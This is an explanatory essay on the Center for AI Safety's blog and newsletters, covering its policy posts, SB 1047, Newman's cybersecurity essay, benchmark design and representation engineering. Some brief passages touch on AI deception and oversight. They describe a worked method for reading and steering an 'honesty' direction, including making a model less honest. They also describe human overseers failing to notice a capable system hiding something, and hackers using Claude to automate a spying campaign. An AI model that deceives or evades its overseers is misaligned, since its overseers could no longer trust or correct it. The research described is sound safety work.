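# The Center for AI Safety blog at safe.ai, 2023–2025

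## What the blog published and how it fitted with the newsletter

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, pronounced "case") is a nonprofit in San Francisco. In *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, it gives its mission as reducing "societal-scale risks" from artificial intelligence, meaning dangers that could harm a whole society or all of humanity, as a pandemic or a nuclear war could. It researches these dangers, works to increase the number of people who study them, and advocates for safety standards.

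CAIS does both technical and conceptual research. Its technical research develops methods and benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems. Many of these systems are language models, which learn to predict text and can then answer questions and carry out tasks. CAIS states in *CAIS AI Safety Research* that it does not pursue research that makes a model safer only by making it more capable in general. Its conceptual research draws on safety engineering, complex systems, international relations and philosophy.

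Field-building means bringing researchers into AI safety and equipping them. CAIS runs a computing cluster and offers an introductory course with the online teaching company Coursera. Its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, works on legislation.

Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, is a machine learning researcher best known for benchmarks. The author note to the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* lists MMLU and MATH, two tests for language models, and ImageNet-C, a robustness test for image classifiers. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of Hendrycks, mentions that he was on Time magazine's first list of influential people in AI, in 2023. In June 2025 CAIS announced that Josué Estrada was joining as chief operating officer.

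### The ten known posts

The Estrada announcement is also the latest known post on CAIS's blog at safe.ai. It was still the top entry on 20 March 2026, nine months after it went up, according to a copy of the blog's index in Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Blog*. CAIS subtitled the blog "Deeper-dive examinations of relevant AI safety topics", which describes some of the posts well, but others are short notices with an estimated reading time of two minutes.

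The blog published at least ten posts between mid-2023 and June 2025. Several are undated, so their place in the order is inferred from other evidence.

The oldest post from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*. It dates from about June 2023, shortly after 30 May, when CAIS released the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence declaration on extinction risk. The wording fits that date, since CAIS calls the European Union's AI Act a proposal and promises its own policy recommendations "soon".

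The blog then published two guest posts by Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who co-founded the company behind Google Docs. The Center for AI Safety reposted much of its writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, where its account posted *Biosecurity and AI* on 27 February 2024 and *Cybersecurity and AI* on 14 March. In a footnote to the second post, Newman quotes a Friday news report from more than two weeks after the 21 February cyberattack on the payment company Change Healthcare, so he must have finished the post on or after 8 March, less than a week before it appeared on the forum.

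*Devising ML Metrics* is harder to date. Thomas Woodside, CAIS's first employee, helped Hendrycks draft it in 2022, but the author note lists Woodside as already working at a think tank in Washington, so CAIS posted it some time later. It may be the index entry dated 6 March 2025, which sits among posts from spring 2024. Somebody may have typed the wrong year, or CAIS may have revised an old post and changed its date. The entry's nine-minute reading time fits the roughly 2,000 words of *Devising ML Metrics*, but it would also fit *Biosecurity and AI*, which is listed as a seven-minute read on the forum, where estimates run slightly lower. The entry's title and true date therefore remain uncertain.

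The September 2024 dates are more certain. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which announced a forecasting bot, is dated 9 September. The Center for AI Safety's call for exam questions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, is listed in the index under 15 September. Scale AI, a data company and CAIS's partner in the project, published a post with the same title a day later (Scale AI, 2024).

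In the table, "CAIS" in the author column means that no individual author is known.

| Date | Post | Author | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| About June 2023 | Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms | CAIS | Policy comment |
| 27 February 2024 (forum date) | Biosecurity and AI | Steve Newman, guest | Policy comment |
| 8–14 March 2024 | Cybersecurity and AI | Steve Newman, guest | Policy comment |
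| Undated; possibly spring 2024 | Devising ML Metrics | Dan Hendrycks, with Thomas Woodside | Research advice |
| 10 April 2024 | A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field | CAIS | Research explainer |
| 29 April 2024 | Representation Engineering | CAIS | Research explainer |
| 10 May 2024 | AI Safety, Ethics, and Society | CAIS | Launch of a textbook and course |
| 9 September 2024 | Superhuman Automated Forecasting | Long Phan, Andrew Zeng, Mantas Mazeika, Adam Khoja, Dan Hendrycks | Launch of a forecasting bot |
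| 15 September 2024 | Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam | Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang | Launch of a benchmark project |
| 23 June 2025 | Josué Estrada Joins Center for AI Safety as Chief Operating Officer | CAIS | Press release |

Eight of the ten posts date from 2024, if *Devising ML Metrics* belongs there, and most of those appeared between late February and mid-May. Several of them involved little or no new writing by CAIS. Newman, an outside contributor, wrote two. *Devising ML Metrics* was a draft from 2022. CAIS's *Representation Engineering* briefly summarizes a paper that CAIS researchers and others had released in October 2023, and its *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* announces a textbook. CAIS seems to have used the blog as a place to put finished work rather than as a publication with a schedule.

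### Three newsletters beside the blog

CAIS did have publications with a schedule. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Publications* lists three separate feeds, which do not include the blog. The feeds are free and carry no advertising, and CAIS pays for them from donations.

CAIS's main newsletter is the *AI Safety Newsletter*, a digest of AI news and policy that it has sent out since April 2023. It is for general readers, and CAIS promises "No technical background required" in the podcast version. An issue typically covers two or three stories and takes five to nine minutes to read. Staff write the newsletter, and the forum lists four people, including Hendrycks, in the byline of the second issue. Most issues in the second half of 2026 carry the names of Laura Hiscott and Hendrycks.

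The ML Safety Newsletter covers machine learning (ML) research papers relevant to safety and security. It is for people who want to follow the technical work, which is one of several subjects the general newsletter covers.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Frontiers* publishes essays, mostly by outside specialists, on AI policy, economics and national security. Its podcast feed has four essays published there between 28 January and 2 March 2026, in recordings of 12 to 23 minutes. Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil proposed catastrophe bonds to insure against extreme AI accidents, and Erich Grunewald and Raghav Akula examined gaps in US export controls on memory chips. Poe Zhao compared the American and Chinese AI industries, and Benjamin Jones wrote about workers whom AI displaces. The newsletter's Hiscott has also written for *AI Frontiers* about chip exports to China.

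Compared with these outlets, the blog had no subject or audience of its own. Newman's two posts were long arguments by an outsider with some expertise, which is what AI Frontiers now publishes. Launch announcements also moved elsewhere. CAIS announced its AI Dashboard, a set of leaderboards that rank leading AI systems on capability and safety tests, in its *AI Safety Newsletter*, and no known blog post covers it. Even in 2024, the blog described the textbook in one sentence, while issue #36 of the newsletter, three weeks later, covered the book's first chapter, on catastrophic risks. The blog probably declined because other outlets took over its functions, though a shortage of writing time would look much the same from outside.

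The newsletter published far more than the blog. It reached issue #28 on 23 December 2023, while the blog has one known post from that year. Fourteen more issues had appeared by 1 October 2024, and the blog published eight posts in all of 2024. Issue #60 came out on 31 July 2025, according to the episode list in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast AI Safety Newsletter*. The blog's only firmly dated post of 2025 is the Estrada announcement. The archive of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* runs to issue #86, on 24 November 2026, compared with ten blog posts counted for 2023–2025.

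Episode counts differ slightly between podcast directories. Play Podcasts lists 31 episodes for 2023, three more than the number of newsletter issues, probably because the feed also includes readings of other CAIS publications.

The newsletter also became more regular. Between December 2023 and October 2024, the gap between issues varied from 12 to 36 days. From 21 July 2026, an issue went out every second Tuesday. Its headlines in those months followed the news closely, which a blog with ten posts in two years could not have done. They covered a dialogue between the United States and China on AI, an accord between six AI companies and the White House, and Anthropic's stock market listing.

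The blog's longer pieces also didn't find a bigger audience than the newsletter when CAIS reposted them. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers vote on posts, *Biosecurity and AI* had 7 points and *Cybersecurity and AI* had 9, while the sixteen newsletter issues from the same period had between 5 and 27 each. Votes on one forum are a weak measure of readership, and CAIS had its own subscribers, but these votes are no evidence that the blog reached people the newsletter missed.

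### Where California's SB 1047 went

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, is the clearest example of what went on the blog and what went in the newsletter. The newsletter began following it before the full bill was introduced. *The Landscape of US AI Legislation* noted that state senator Scott Wiener had introduced a "bill of intent", an outline with the details still to come.

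When the full bill arrived, the AI Safety Newsletter made it the lead story of issue #31, on 21 February 2024, and explained it provision by provision. The bill applied only to models that might surpass every model already established as safe. Their developers would have to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) from theft and be able to shut the model down completely. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of helping someone cause a "critical harm", which included weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and economic damage above $500 million. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of customers who wanted large amounts of computing power. The bill would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

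Enforcement would rely mainly on companies certifying their own compliance. A new state office would collect the information, and California's attorney general could sue if there was evidence of a violation. Judges could then fine the company up to 30 percent of the model's development cost. If public safety was in imminent danger, they could order the company to shut down or destroy the model.

CAIS had an interest in the bill. A note in brackets in the first paragraph about it disclosed that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had co-sponsored it, so readers could allow for that interest. In California, a bill's sponsor can be an outside group that promotes it and often helps to draft it, which is a much closer tie than an endorsement. The coverage favoured the bill. The writers called it "a significant step towards legal liability" and argued that companies have strong commercial reasons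 to drop voluntary promises. They named two weaknesses, self-certification and the limit to developers in California, but did not discuss the case against the bill. The newsletter returned to the subject in issues #40 (21 August) and #42 (1 October).

The blog published almost nothing about the bill in Sacramento. Newman's biosecurity post reached the forum six days after issue #31 of the newsletter, and the cybersecurity post three weeks after that issue. Newman wanted identity checks on buyers of synthetic DNA, tests to stop the release of models that could help someone make a virus, and regulation of AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Neither post mentions the bill, although it was pending at the time and both discuss issues it addressed. Newman was a guest writing about problems rather than legislation, so CAIS may not have chosen to leave the bill out.

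The only known mention of SB 1047 on the blog is in the forecasting post of 9 September. In listing uses for their bot, Phan and colleagues suggested that a news story about SB 1047 could include the bill's probability of becoming law. They did not explain the bill or mention the Action Fund's part in it. Three weeks later, issue #42 of the newsletter led with Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of the bill.

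## The Statement on AI Risk and the posts on policy

The Statement on AI Risk, which CAIS released on 30 May 2023, is one sentence of 22 words. Its signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as "pandemics and nuclear war". They give no probability or date, and they don't explain how AI might cause extinction or what governments should do about it.

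CAIS kept the statement short on purpose. Roose (2023) quotes Hendrycks in the New York Times report *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* as not wanting to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", since that "dilutes the message". People who disagreed about the most likely danger or the best remedy could still sign. According to the introductory note to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, so the public list of signatories was also meant to show them how many others shared that concern.

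In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, gathered over 1,000 signatures on a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. Fewer people from the industry signed it than later signed CAIS's statement, and leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected the pause. Two months after the letter, senior people at all three companies signed CAIS's one-sentence statement, which didn't commit them to anything. The signatures are good evidence that many experts took the risk of extinction seriously, but not that they agreed on anything else.

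### Who signed, and how governments responded

More than 350 people had signed the statement by the day of release. CAIS confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories included three chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, also signed. Other signatories included professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

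No leader from Meta signed the statement, as CAIS noted in its press release. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was the most conspicuous absence.

In the press release, Hendrycks argued mostly by analogy. Nuclear scientists had discussed the dangers of an atomic bomb before anyone built one, and he wanted the same conversations about AI. He also argued that because the public had hardly thought about pandemics before COVID-19, it was "not too early to put guardrails in place". Both comparisons are good arguments for preparing early, but neither helps to show that AI could cause extinction. Nuclear scientists could point to a specific mechanism, the chain reaction, and pandemics had killed millions of people before 2020. The press release contains no comparable account of how AI would cause extinction. David Krueger, a Cambridge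 computer scientist who helped to promote the Statement, told Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press that there were "a lot of different ways for things to go badly", which may be right but is hard to test.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the Statement online and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* also described a change of tone in Washington. A few months earlier the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI, and now the administration's new research strategy called for work on "existential risk". The White House released that strategy on 23 May, a week before the Statement, so it was not a response to the Statement.

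### Two objections

Some critics thought AI companies' warnings of catastrophe distracted people from regulating the harms AI was already causing. In O'Brien's report, Hendrycks replied that society could manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" of systems that generate text and images while starting to address "potential catastrophes around the corner".

This is surely correct as a claim about what societies can do. But the critics were worried about what politicians would do with limited time, and Hendrycks gave no evidence on that. CAIS gave a better answer a week later by endorsing measures against present harms in its first policy post.

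The other objection was about motives. Many people online suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to favour themselves and burden their rivals. The critics who feared distraction also complained of hype, since an executive who warns that a product might end humanity is also advertising its power. Hendrycks's reply doesn't address this. The best defence is that most signatories were academics with no company to protect, and that Hinton had just left Google to speak freely. But professors have interests too, and some may prefer discussing a distant danger to discussing harms to which their own work contributes.

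Signing also required very little of the companies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #12*, from the same summer, links to a report that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union not to treat GPT-4 as "high-risk" under its planned AI Act, and that EU regulators had agreed. Altman's signature did not commit OpenAI to accepting regulation. The lobbying doesn't prove bad faith, since someone can fear extinction and still think a particular law is badly drafted.

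### Three proposals for present and future harms

In the one-page post *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) argued that each of three proposals other people had made for today's problems would also reduce future dangers. CAIS was trying to find common ground with researchers who study the fairness, transparency and ethics of AI. In the newsletter, staff described the aim as building "a broad coalition".

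Two of the proposals come from a policy brief that the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, released in April 2023 with researchers from several other organisations. In the brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) argued that the AI Act should cover general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can adapt to many tasks. They wrote about hate speech, bias and privacy, and never mentioned extinction. Timnit Gebru is a well-known critic of the focus on extinction, so CAIS was borrowing from people who were unlikely to sign its Statement.

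| Proposal | Source named by CAIS | Present harm | Future risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability for AI harms | AI Now Institute | Misinformation, biased algorithms | Companies treating safety as an afterthought |
| Regulation throughout a product's life | AI Now Institute | Biased algorithms, unpaid use of copyrighted work | Systems trained towards the wrong goals; overly fast progress |
| Human oversight | The EU's draft AI Act | Biased algorithms, false information | Hazardous systems that nobody stops in time |

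CAIS took a narrow argument about the AI Act as support for better liability law overall. Gebru and colleagues were objecting to an exception in one draft that would have let a developer escape its duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its model's instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Responsibility would then have fallen on the smaller firms that build products with the model and usually can't inspect its training data.

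Liability can reduce future risk, but only up to a point. The threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful if the victim can sue, win and collect. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on communications policy, points out in *Liability Rules and Standards* that victims often can't prove that an AI system harmed them, or don't even realise it. The incentive also fails for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. Liability should work best against harms in between, such as a cyberattack with identifiable victims and damages the developer could pay. For anything worse, the state has to be able to act before the harm is done, as SB 1047 would have allowed in California.

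The second proposal was to regulate developers from data collection onwards, as well as the businesses that use the finished model. Gebru and colleagues had a strong practical argument for this. If a model has learned a bias or memorised somebody's medical records, every product built on it may inherit the problem. The same reasoning applies to dangerous capabilities, which also originate with the developer.

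CAIS's own argument was weaker. It suggested that rules on training data could help to prevent goal misspecification, which means training a system towards a target that differs from what its developers want. Data can contribute to this, for example when people rate a model's answers and reward the ones that merely sound right. But an inspector looking for bias or copyright violations would probably not check for that, and the fault may lie in the scoring rule rather than the data. CAIS also hoped that stricter data rules would slow "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research". They might, but Gebru and colleagues had not asked for a slowdown, and allies who want fair data may not like their proposal being used for that purpose.

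CAIS also left out the brief's warning to regulators not to endorse narrow benchmarks. Gebru and colleagues argued that a model can score well overall and still fail particular groups of people, and that companies may treat the test as a formality. CAIS is a leading maker of benchmarks, so a reply would have been useful.

CAIS supported its third proposal, human oversight, with a misplaced quotation. It cited the draft AI Act on the need for a human to be able to "intercede in order to override a decision". In the next day's newsletter, staff credited the same words to the AI Now Institute, whose brief does not contain them. They come from a European Parliament amendment, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The amendment includes them in a list of factors for the European Commission to weigh when it decides which uses of AI count as high-risk, and the list doesn't oblige anyone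 to provide oversight. CAIS was still broadly right about the law, because a different article contains that duty. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the version now in force, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor, interpret and override them.

It is harder to say whether such oversight works. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, finds that the law only partly puts into practice the hope that human overseers will reduce bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, went further in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The assumptions it lists as mistaken include that overseers have the authority to decide, that they have suitable means to override the system, and that people and machines work better together. These problems seem likely to get worse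 with the hazardous systems CAIS had in mind. An overseer who can't reliably spot a biased loan decision has little chance of noticing that a capable system is hiding something, and may have much less time to do so.

Of the three proposals, regulating developers has the strongest link between present and future harms, although CAIS gave the weakest reasoning for it. The link is weakest for human oversight, because a nominal overseer may not stop anything.

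### The promised recommendations

No known blog post contains the policy recommendations that CAIS had promised. The closest document is a submission to NTIA, which had asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 of them from individuals, and posted them on Regulations.gov.

CAIS contributed a comment to that collection, and issue #12 of the newsletter summarizes its position. CAIS backed licensing for the most advanced models, to reduce the competitive pressure on companies to cut corners. Under the system staff described in the newsletter, before training such a model, a company might have to protect it against theft, plan for incidents and review risky research internally. After developing the model, the company might have to show that it was safe, as a drug maker must for a new medicine. This would move the burden of proof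 from the regulator to the developer.

The objection about company interests applies here too, because Altman had recommended a licensing agency to the US Senate that May. The Center for AI Safety answered that startups and open-source developers would "likely be unaffected", since only a handful of models would need a licence. The burden would then fall on the biggest companies, which is the opposite of what a cartel would want. But a startup that grew enough to compete with them would also need a licence, from an agency that had so far dealt only with its rivals.

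NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, published in March 2024, favoured more federal support for independent audits and for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It also noted that commenters had cited the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices before sale, a precedent similar to the one in CAIS's newsletter.

The United States has since gained something like licensing by other means. The Trump administration reportedly completed a framework for frontier models in August 2026 and declined to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it "'voluntary' in name only". The framework lacks the public standard that CAIS's argument needs. A licence can discourage corner-cutting only if companies know what standard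 they and their competitors must meet, and outsiders can't check a standard that hasn't been published.

### Steve Newman on the "cyberattack overhang"

Newman's March 2024 guest essay for the Center for AI Safety covers one danger in much more detail than the Statement or the policy post. Newman argues that power grids, water plants and ports keep running mostly because capable attackers choose to leave them alone, and less because of their defences. Newman calls this gap between what attackers could do and what they have done a "cyberattack overhang".

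The essay's best evidence for an overhang is Volt Typhoon, the name US agencies use for a long Chinese operation to gain access to American infrastructure networks. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing for possible disruption later. An overhang would look like this, with attackers who already have access but refrain from using it. Other examples are less convincing. Southwest Airlines cancelled over 15,000 flights in December 2022 when its crew scheduling system collapsed, but a blizzard set that off, as Newman admits in a footnote. The collapse shows how much transport depends on software, but it is weak evidence about attackers.

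Governments hold back partly because they fear retaliation. Newman worries that AI will give similar abilities to criminals and other groups with less to lose. Victims often struggle to identify an attacker, so a small group's attack could set two states against each other.

Newman does not think AI must favour attackers. A perfectly designed and maintained system would have no flaws for even a perfect attacker to exploit. AI could bring real systems closer to that ideal by finding bugs, rewriting old code in safer languages and perhaps proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified. Defenders also tend to have more data about their own systems, and AI benefits from data.

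The trouble is that many defenders don't use the protection they already have. Owners forget about old machines, manufacturers go out of business, and regulations can make it slow to update a medical device. The US cybersecurity agency CISA sometimes needs a subpoena just to find out who owns a vulnerable system, and owners leave most of the problems it detects unfixed that year. Attackers need only adopt a new AI tool themselves, while defence depends on millions of people each doing their part. Newman's remedies, in five groups, mostly try to reduce that dependence:

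- Build software with fewer flaws, using modern languages and AI coding tools, and replace passwords with passkeys, which users can't be tricked into revealing.
- Let professional organisations scan the internet for weaknesses and warn the owners, and have cloud and network companies provide protection by default. Nobody currently has the job of scanning everything, and researchers who try it risk lawsuits.
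- Make security updates easier to install, including on products whose maker no longer exists, and simplify the regulations that delay them.
- Copy the safety culture of airlines, with compulsory reporting of near-misses, protection for whistleblowers, and investigations that look for lessons rather than someone to blame. Rating agencies could score software companies on results.
- Test advanced AI models for new abilities that would help attackers, and delay release until defenders have had time to prepare.

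The fourth group addresses the problem that motivates CAIS's liability proposal. When a company loses its customers' data, the customers suffer most of the damage, so the company has too little reason to prevent it. Newman would correct this through publicity and ratings instead of lawsuits. This avoids having to prove harm in court, but it works only if customers read the ratings and can switch companies.

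### Newman's forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Newman expected AI to help attackers first and defenders perhaps more in the end. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) makes a similar forecast. It says AI will probably favour attackers in the near term, because it shortens the steps of an attack more easily than it speeds up careful repairs across an organisation. Over the longer term, sustained investment could tip the balance towards defence. This agreement lends the forecast some support, but it rests on judgement, and the report acknowledges that there is no widely accepted way to track what AI can do in cybersecurity.

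Newman also wrote that AI would "soon plausibly" automate a cyberattack from start to finish. This proved nearly right. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, with people stepping in at a few decisions. However, Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state, while Newman was more worried about groups without state backing.

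Newman proposed holding models back, but the National Academies experts doubt this approach. They think controlled access may gain time but is unlikely to last, because the technology spreads so quickly around the world. Newman similarly said that safeguards on open-source models are hard to enforce, and argued that restrictions on AI "cannot be our only line of defense".

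## How the blog explained AI research

Besides regulation, one way to influence AI developers is to write the tests that researchers compete on, as Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside described in two essays on the CAIS blog.

Both essays date from 2022. CAIS posted *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field* in April 2024, but the essay refers to 2022 as the present, and the discussion site LessWrong carries it as *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field [Pragmatic AI Safety #2]*, the second part of a series. *Devising ML Metrics*, a draft from 2022, still refers to "our last post", presumably a leftover from a series.

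### Benchmarks as a means of influence

Hendrycks and Woodside argue that machine learning researchers work on what they can measure. A score shows whether a new method beats an old one, and it reveals small improvements that other people can build on. Their main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Few of the researchers who competed on it cared much about classifying cats, but their work produced many standard components of neural networks. If someone can turn a safety problem into a test that good, researchers may work on it even if they aren't convinced that AI is dangerous.

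A benchmark can also outlive the methods tested on it. Hendrycks and Woodside compare breakthroughs in machine learning to tsunamis that wipe out earlier techniques. They write that someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique still in use in 2022, but could have built a lasting dataset or recruited researchers. They also expected a tsunami to hit reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. That was a good guess, since AI companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason.

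ImageNet is a rare success, though, and a theory built on it will make benchmarks look more powerful than most of them are. In *Devising ML Metrics* the Center for AI Safety concedes that a single serious fault can ruin a benchmark, and that researchers prefer the ones other researchers already use. The rest of the essay is advice on improving the odds. Its main criteria are:

- Make an improvement of 1% detectable, which usually takes at least a few thousand test questions.
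- Report one headline number, because nobody remembers a dozen.
- Give the scale a clear floor and ceiling, and include the scores of random guessing and of people.
- Choose tasks on which current systems do badly, as CAIS later did with Humanity's Last Exam. If scores already stand at 90%, researchers will assume there is little left to do.
- Don't rely on people to grade the answers. Human grading is expensive, universities need ethical approval for it, and it suggests that the designers haven't worked out what good performance is.
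- Include many sources of variation, such as questions by different writers. A program can generate endless arithmetic problems, but they may all have the same structure, which makes the test easier to game.

Some dangers, such as a model manipulating the people it talks to, are hard to test without people. The essay doesn't mention this drawback of the rule against human grading.

Simple statistics support the first criterion. If a model has a probability p of answering each of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score, meaning the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

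√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that gets half of 200 questions right, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a one-point improvement would be too small to distinguish from chance. With 3,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.9 points.

Models normally answer the same questions, so only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If those make up 5% of 3,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points, and a one-point difference exceeds two standard errors, a common threshold. "A few thousand" is therefore reasonable for comparing a model with a slightly improved version of itself. Two unrelated models will disagree more often and need a longer test. If the models took separate tests, both scores would contain errors, and a one-point difference would need about 20,000 questions per test to reach the same threshold.

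### What a single score can hide

The advice to report one number is riskier. A model could score 99% on seven parts of a benchmark and 27% on the eighth and still average 90%. If the eighth part covers requests for help with weapons, the average hides a dangerous weakness. Hendrycks and Woodside call resisting averaging "a very bad idea", but their reasons only support having a headline number, and researchers can print the separate scores underneath it.

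A worse problem is that the number may not measure safety at all. CAIS researchers examined this two years after the essays in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), whose title refers to presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, and combined them into a single capability score for each model using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings matched. In the table, 100% would mean an identical order and −100% a reversed one. Every benchmark is scored so that higher means safer.

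| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

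For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. By this standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are close to capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem, so a company could raise its "safety" scores just by training a larger model. Hendrycks, a co-author, had helped create ETHICS.

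One of their results is relevant to the advice to use a single number. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of this, mixes calibration with accuracy, and across chat models it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%. Although both measures give researchers a single number, only the second is very useful for judging calibration.

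Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low, but with only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%. The figures around 80% are much more reliable. They show that scores on these tests would probably rise anyway as models improved, not that truthfulness or ethics is unimportant.

A safety benchmark can meet the criteria in *Devising ML Metrics*, with thousands of questions, low starting scores and a clear ceiling, and still measure general ability. It may even become popular for that reason, since each larger model visibly improves on it. Ren and colleagues recommend that designers of safety benchmarks report how scores correlate with capability, which would be a sensible addition to the criteria.

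### How representation engineering works

Another CAIS post from April 2024 explained representation engineering, which studies what happens inside a model, whereas most benchmarks measure its output. When a language model processes text, each layer turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations. Representation engineers treat each list as a point in space and look for a direction in that space that corresponds to a trait such as honesty. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the main alternative, start with individual neurons and the connections between them.

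Andy Zou and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities set out the method in the October 2023 paper that the post summarizes. For honesty, it works like this:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the trait. Zou's team told a model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, or a dishonest one, and followed both instructions with the same statement.
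2. Record the activations at a chosen layer. Call them h⁺ for the honest prompt and h⁻ for the dishonest one.
3. Find the direction v that separates the two groups. The simplest choice is the average of the differences h⁺ − h⁻. Zou's team mostly applied principal component analysis to the differences, typically with between 5 and 128 examples.
4. Read new activations h by calculating the score h · v, which means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. A high score suggests honesty.
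5. Change the model's behaviour by replacing h with h + αv for more honesty, or h − αv for less, where α sets the strength.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers. On one statement, the honest prompt gives (5, 6) and the dishonest prompt gives (2, 2). On another, they give (1, 11) and (−2, 7). Neither number alone separates honest from dishonest, because the ranges overlap. But subtracting the dishonest pair from the honest pair gives (3, 4) both times, which scaled to length 1 is v = (0.6, 0.8). Projected onto v, the honest points score 7.8 and 9.4, and the dishonest ones 2.8 and 4.4. A cut-off halfway between the two groups' averages is 6.1.

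A new activation of (4, 2) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0, on the dishonest side. Adding 5v moves it to (7, 6), which scores 9.0. The later layers then use the altered numbers, which may change the model's answer.

In its post, the Center for AI Safety compares the method to an MRI scan of a human brain. The analogy suits the reading step, but adding a vector is more like stimulating the brain. Adding a vector also provides stronger evidence, because a direction can separate two groups without affecting behaviour. Zou and colleagues found an example when they looked for a direction for utility, meaning how desirable a situation is. The direction that classified situations most accurately had little or no effect on the model's output when they added it.

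### What the summary left out

The Center for AI Safety wrote that its approach "materially" improves performance on TruthfulQA, but gave no figures. The paper includes figures for a multiple-choice version of the test and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with 7 billion (7B) and 13 billion (13B) parameters, the adjustable values in a model.

| Method | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0% | 35.9% |
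| Fixed direction added | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Small trained add-on | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| New direction for each input | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The 13B model's best gain was 18.1 points. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the standard error of each score is about 1.7 points, and chance can't explain the gain. The post's word "materially" is therefore fair, but a reader would probably assume the result came from the fixed direction, which gained only 6.5 points. To get 18.1, Zou and colleagues ran every input through the model with both a truthful and an untruthful prompt and used the difference between the two each time, which took more than three times as much computation.

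It is less clear that the gain was in honesty. Zou and colleagues concluded that the models often represented the right answer internally but gave a wrong one, and they called this dishonesty. However, the 13B model reached 50.3% accuracy when simply asked to rate how truthful each answer was, without any change to its activations. The standard way of scoring the test may have hidden much of the model's knowledge. Training the add-on for honesty also raised scores on ordinary question-answering tests, so the direction may partly represent correctness. That would fit the later finding in *Safetywashing* that TruthfulQA mostly tracks general ability, although Zou and colleagues compared versions of the same model.

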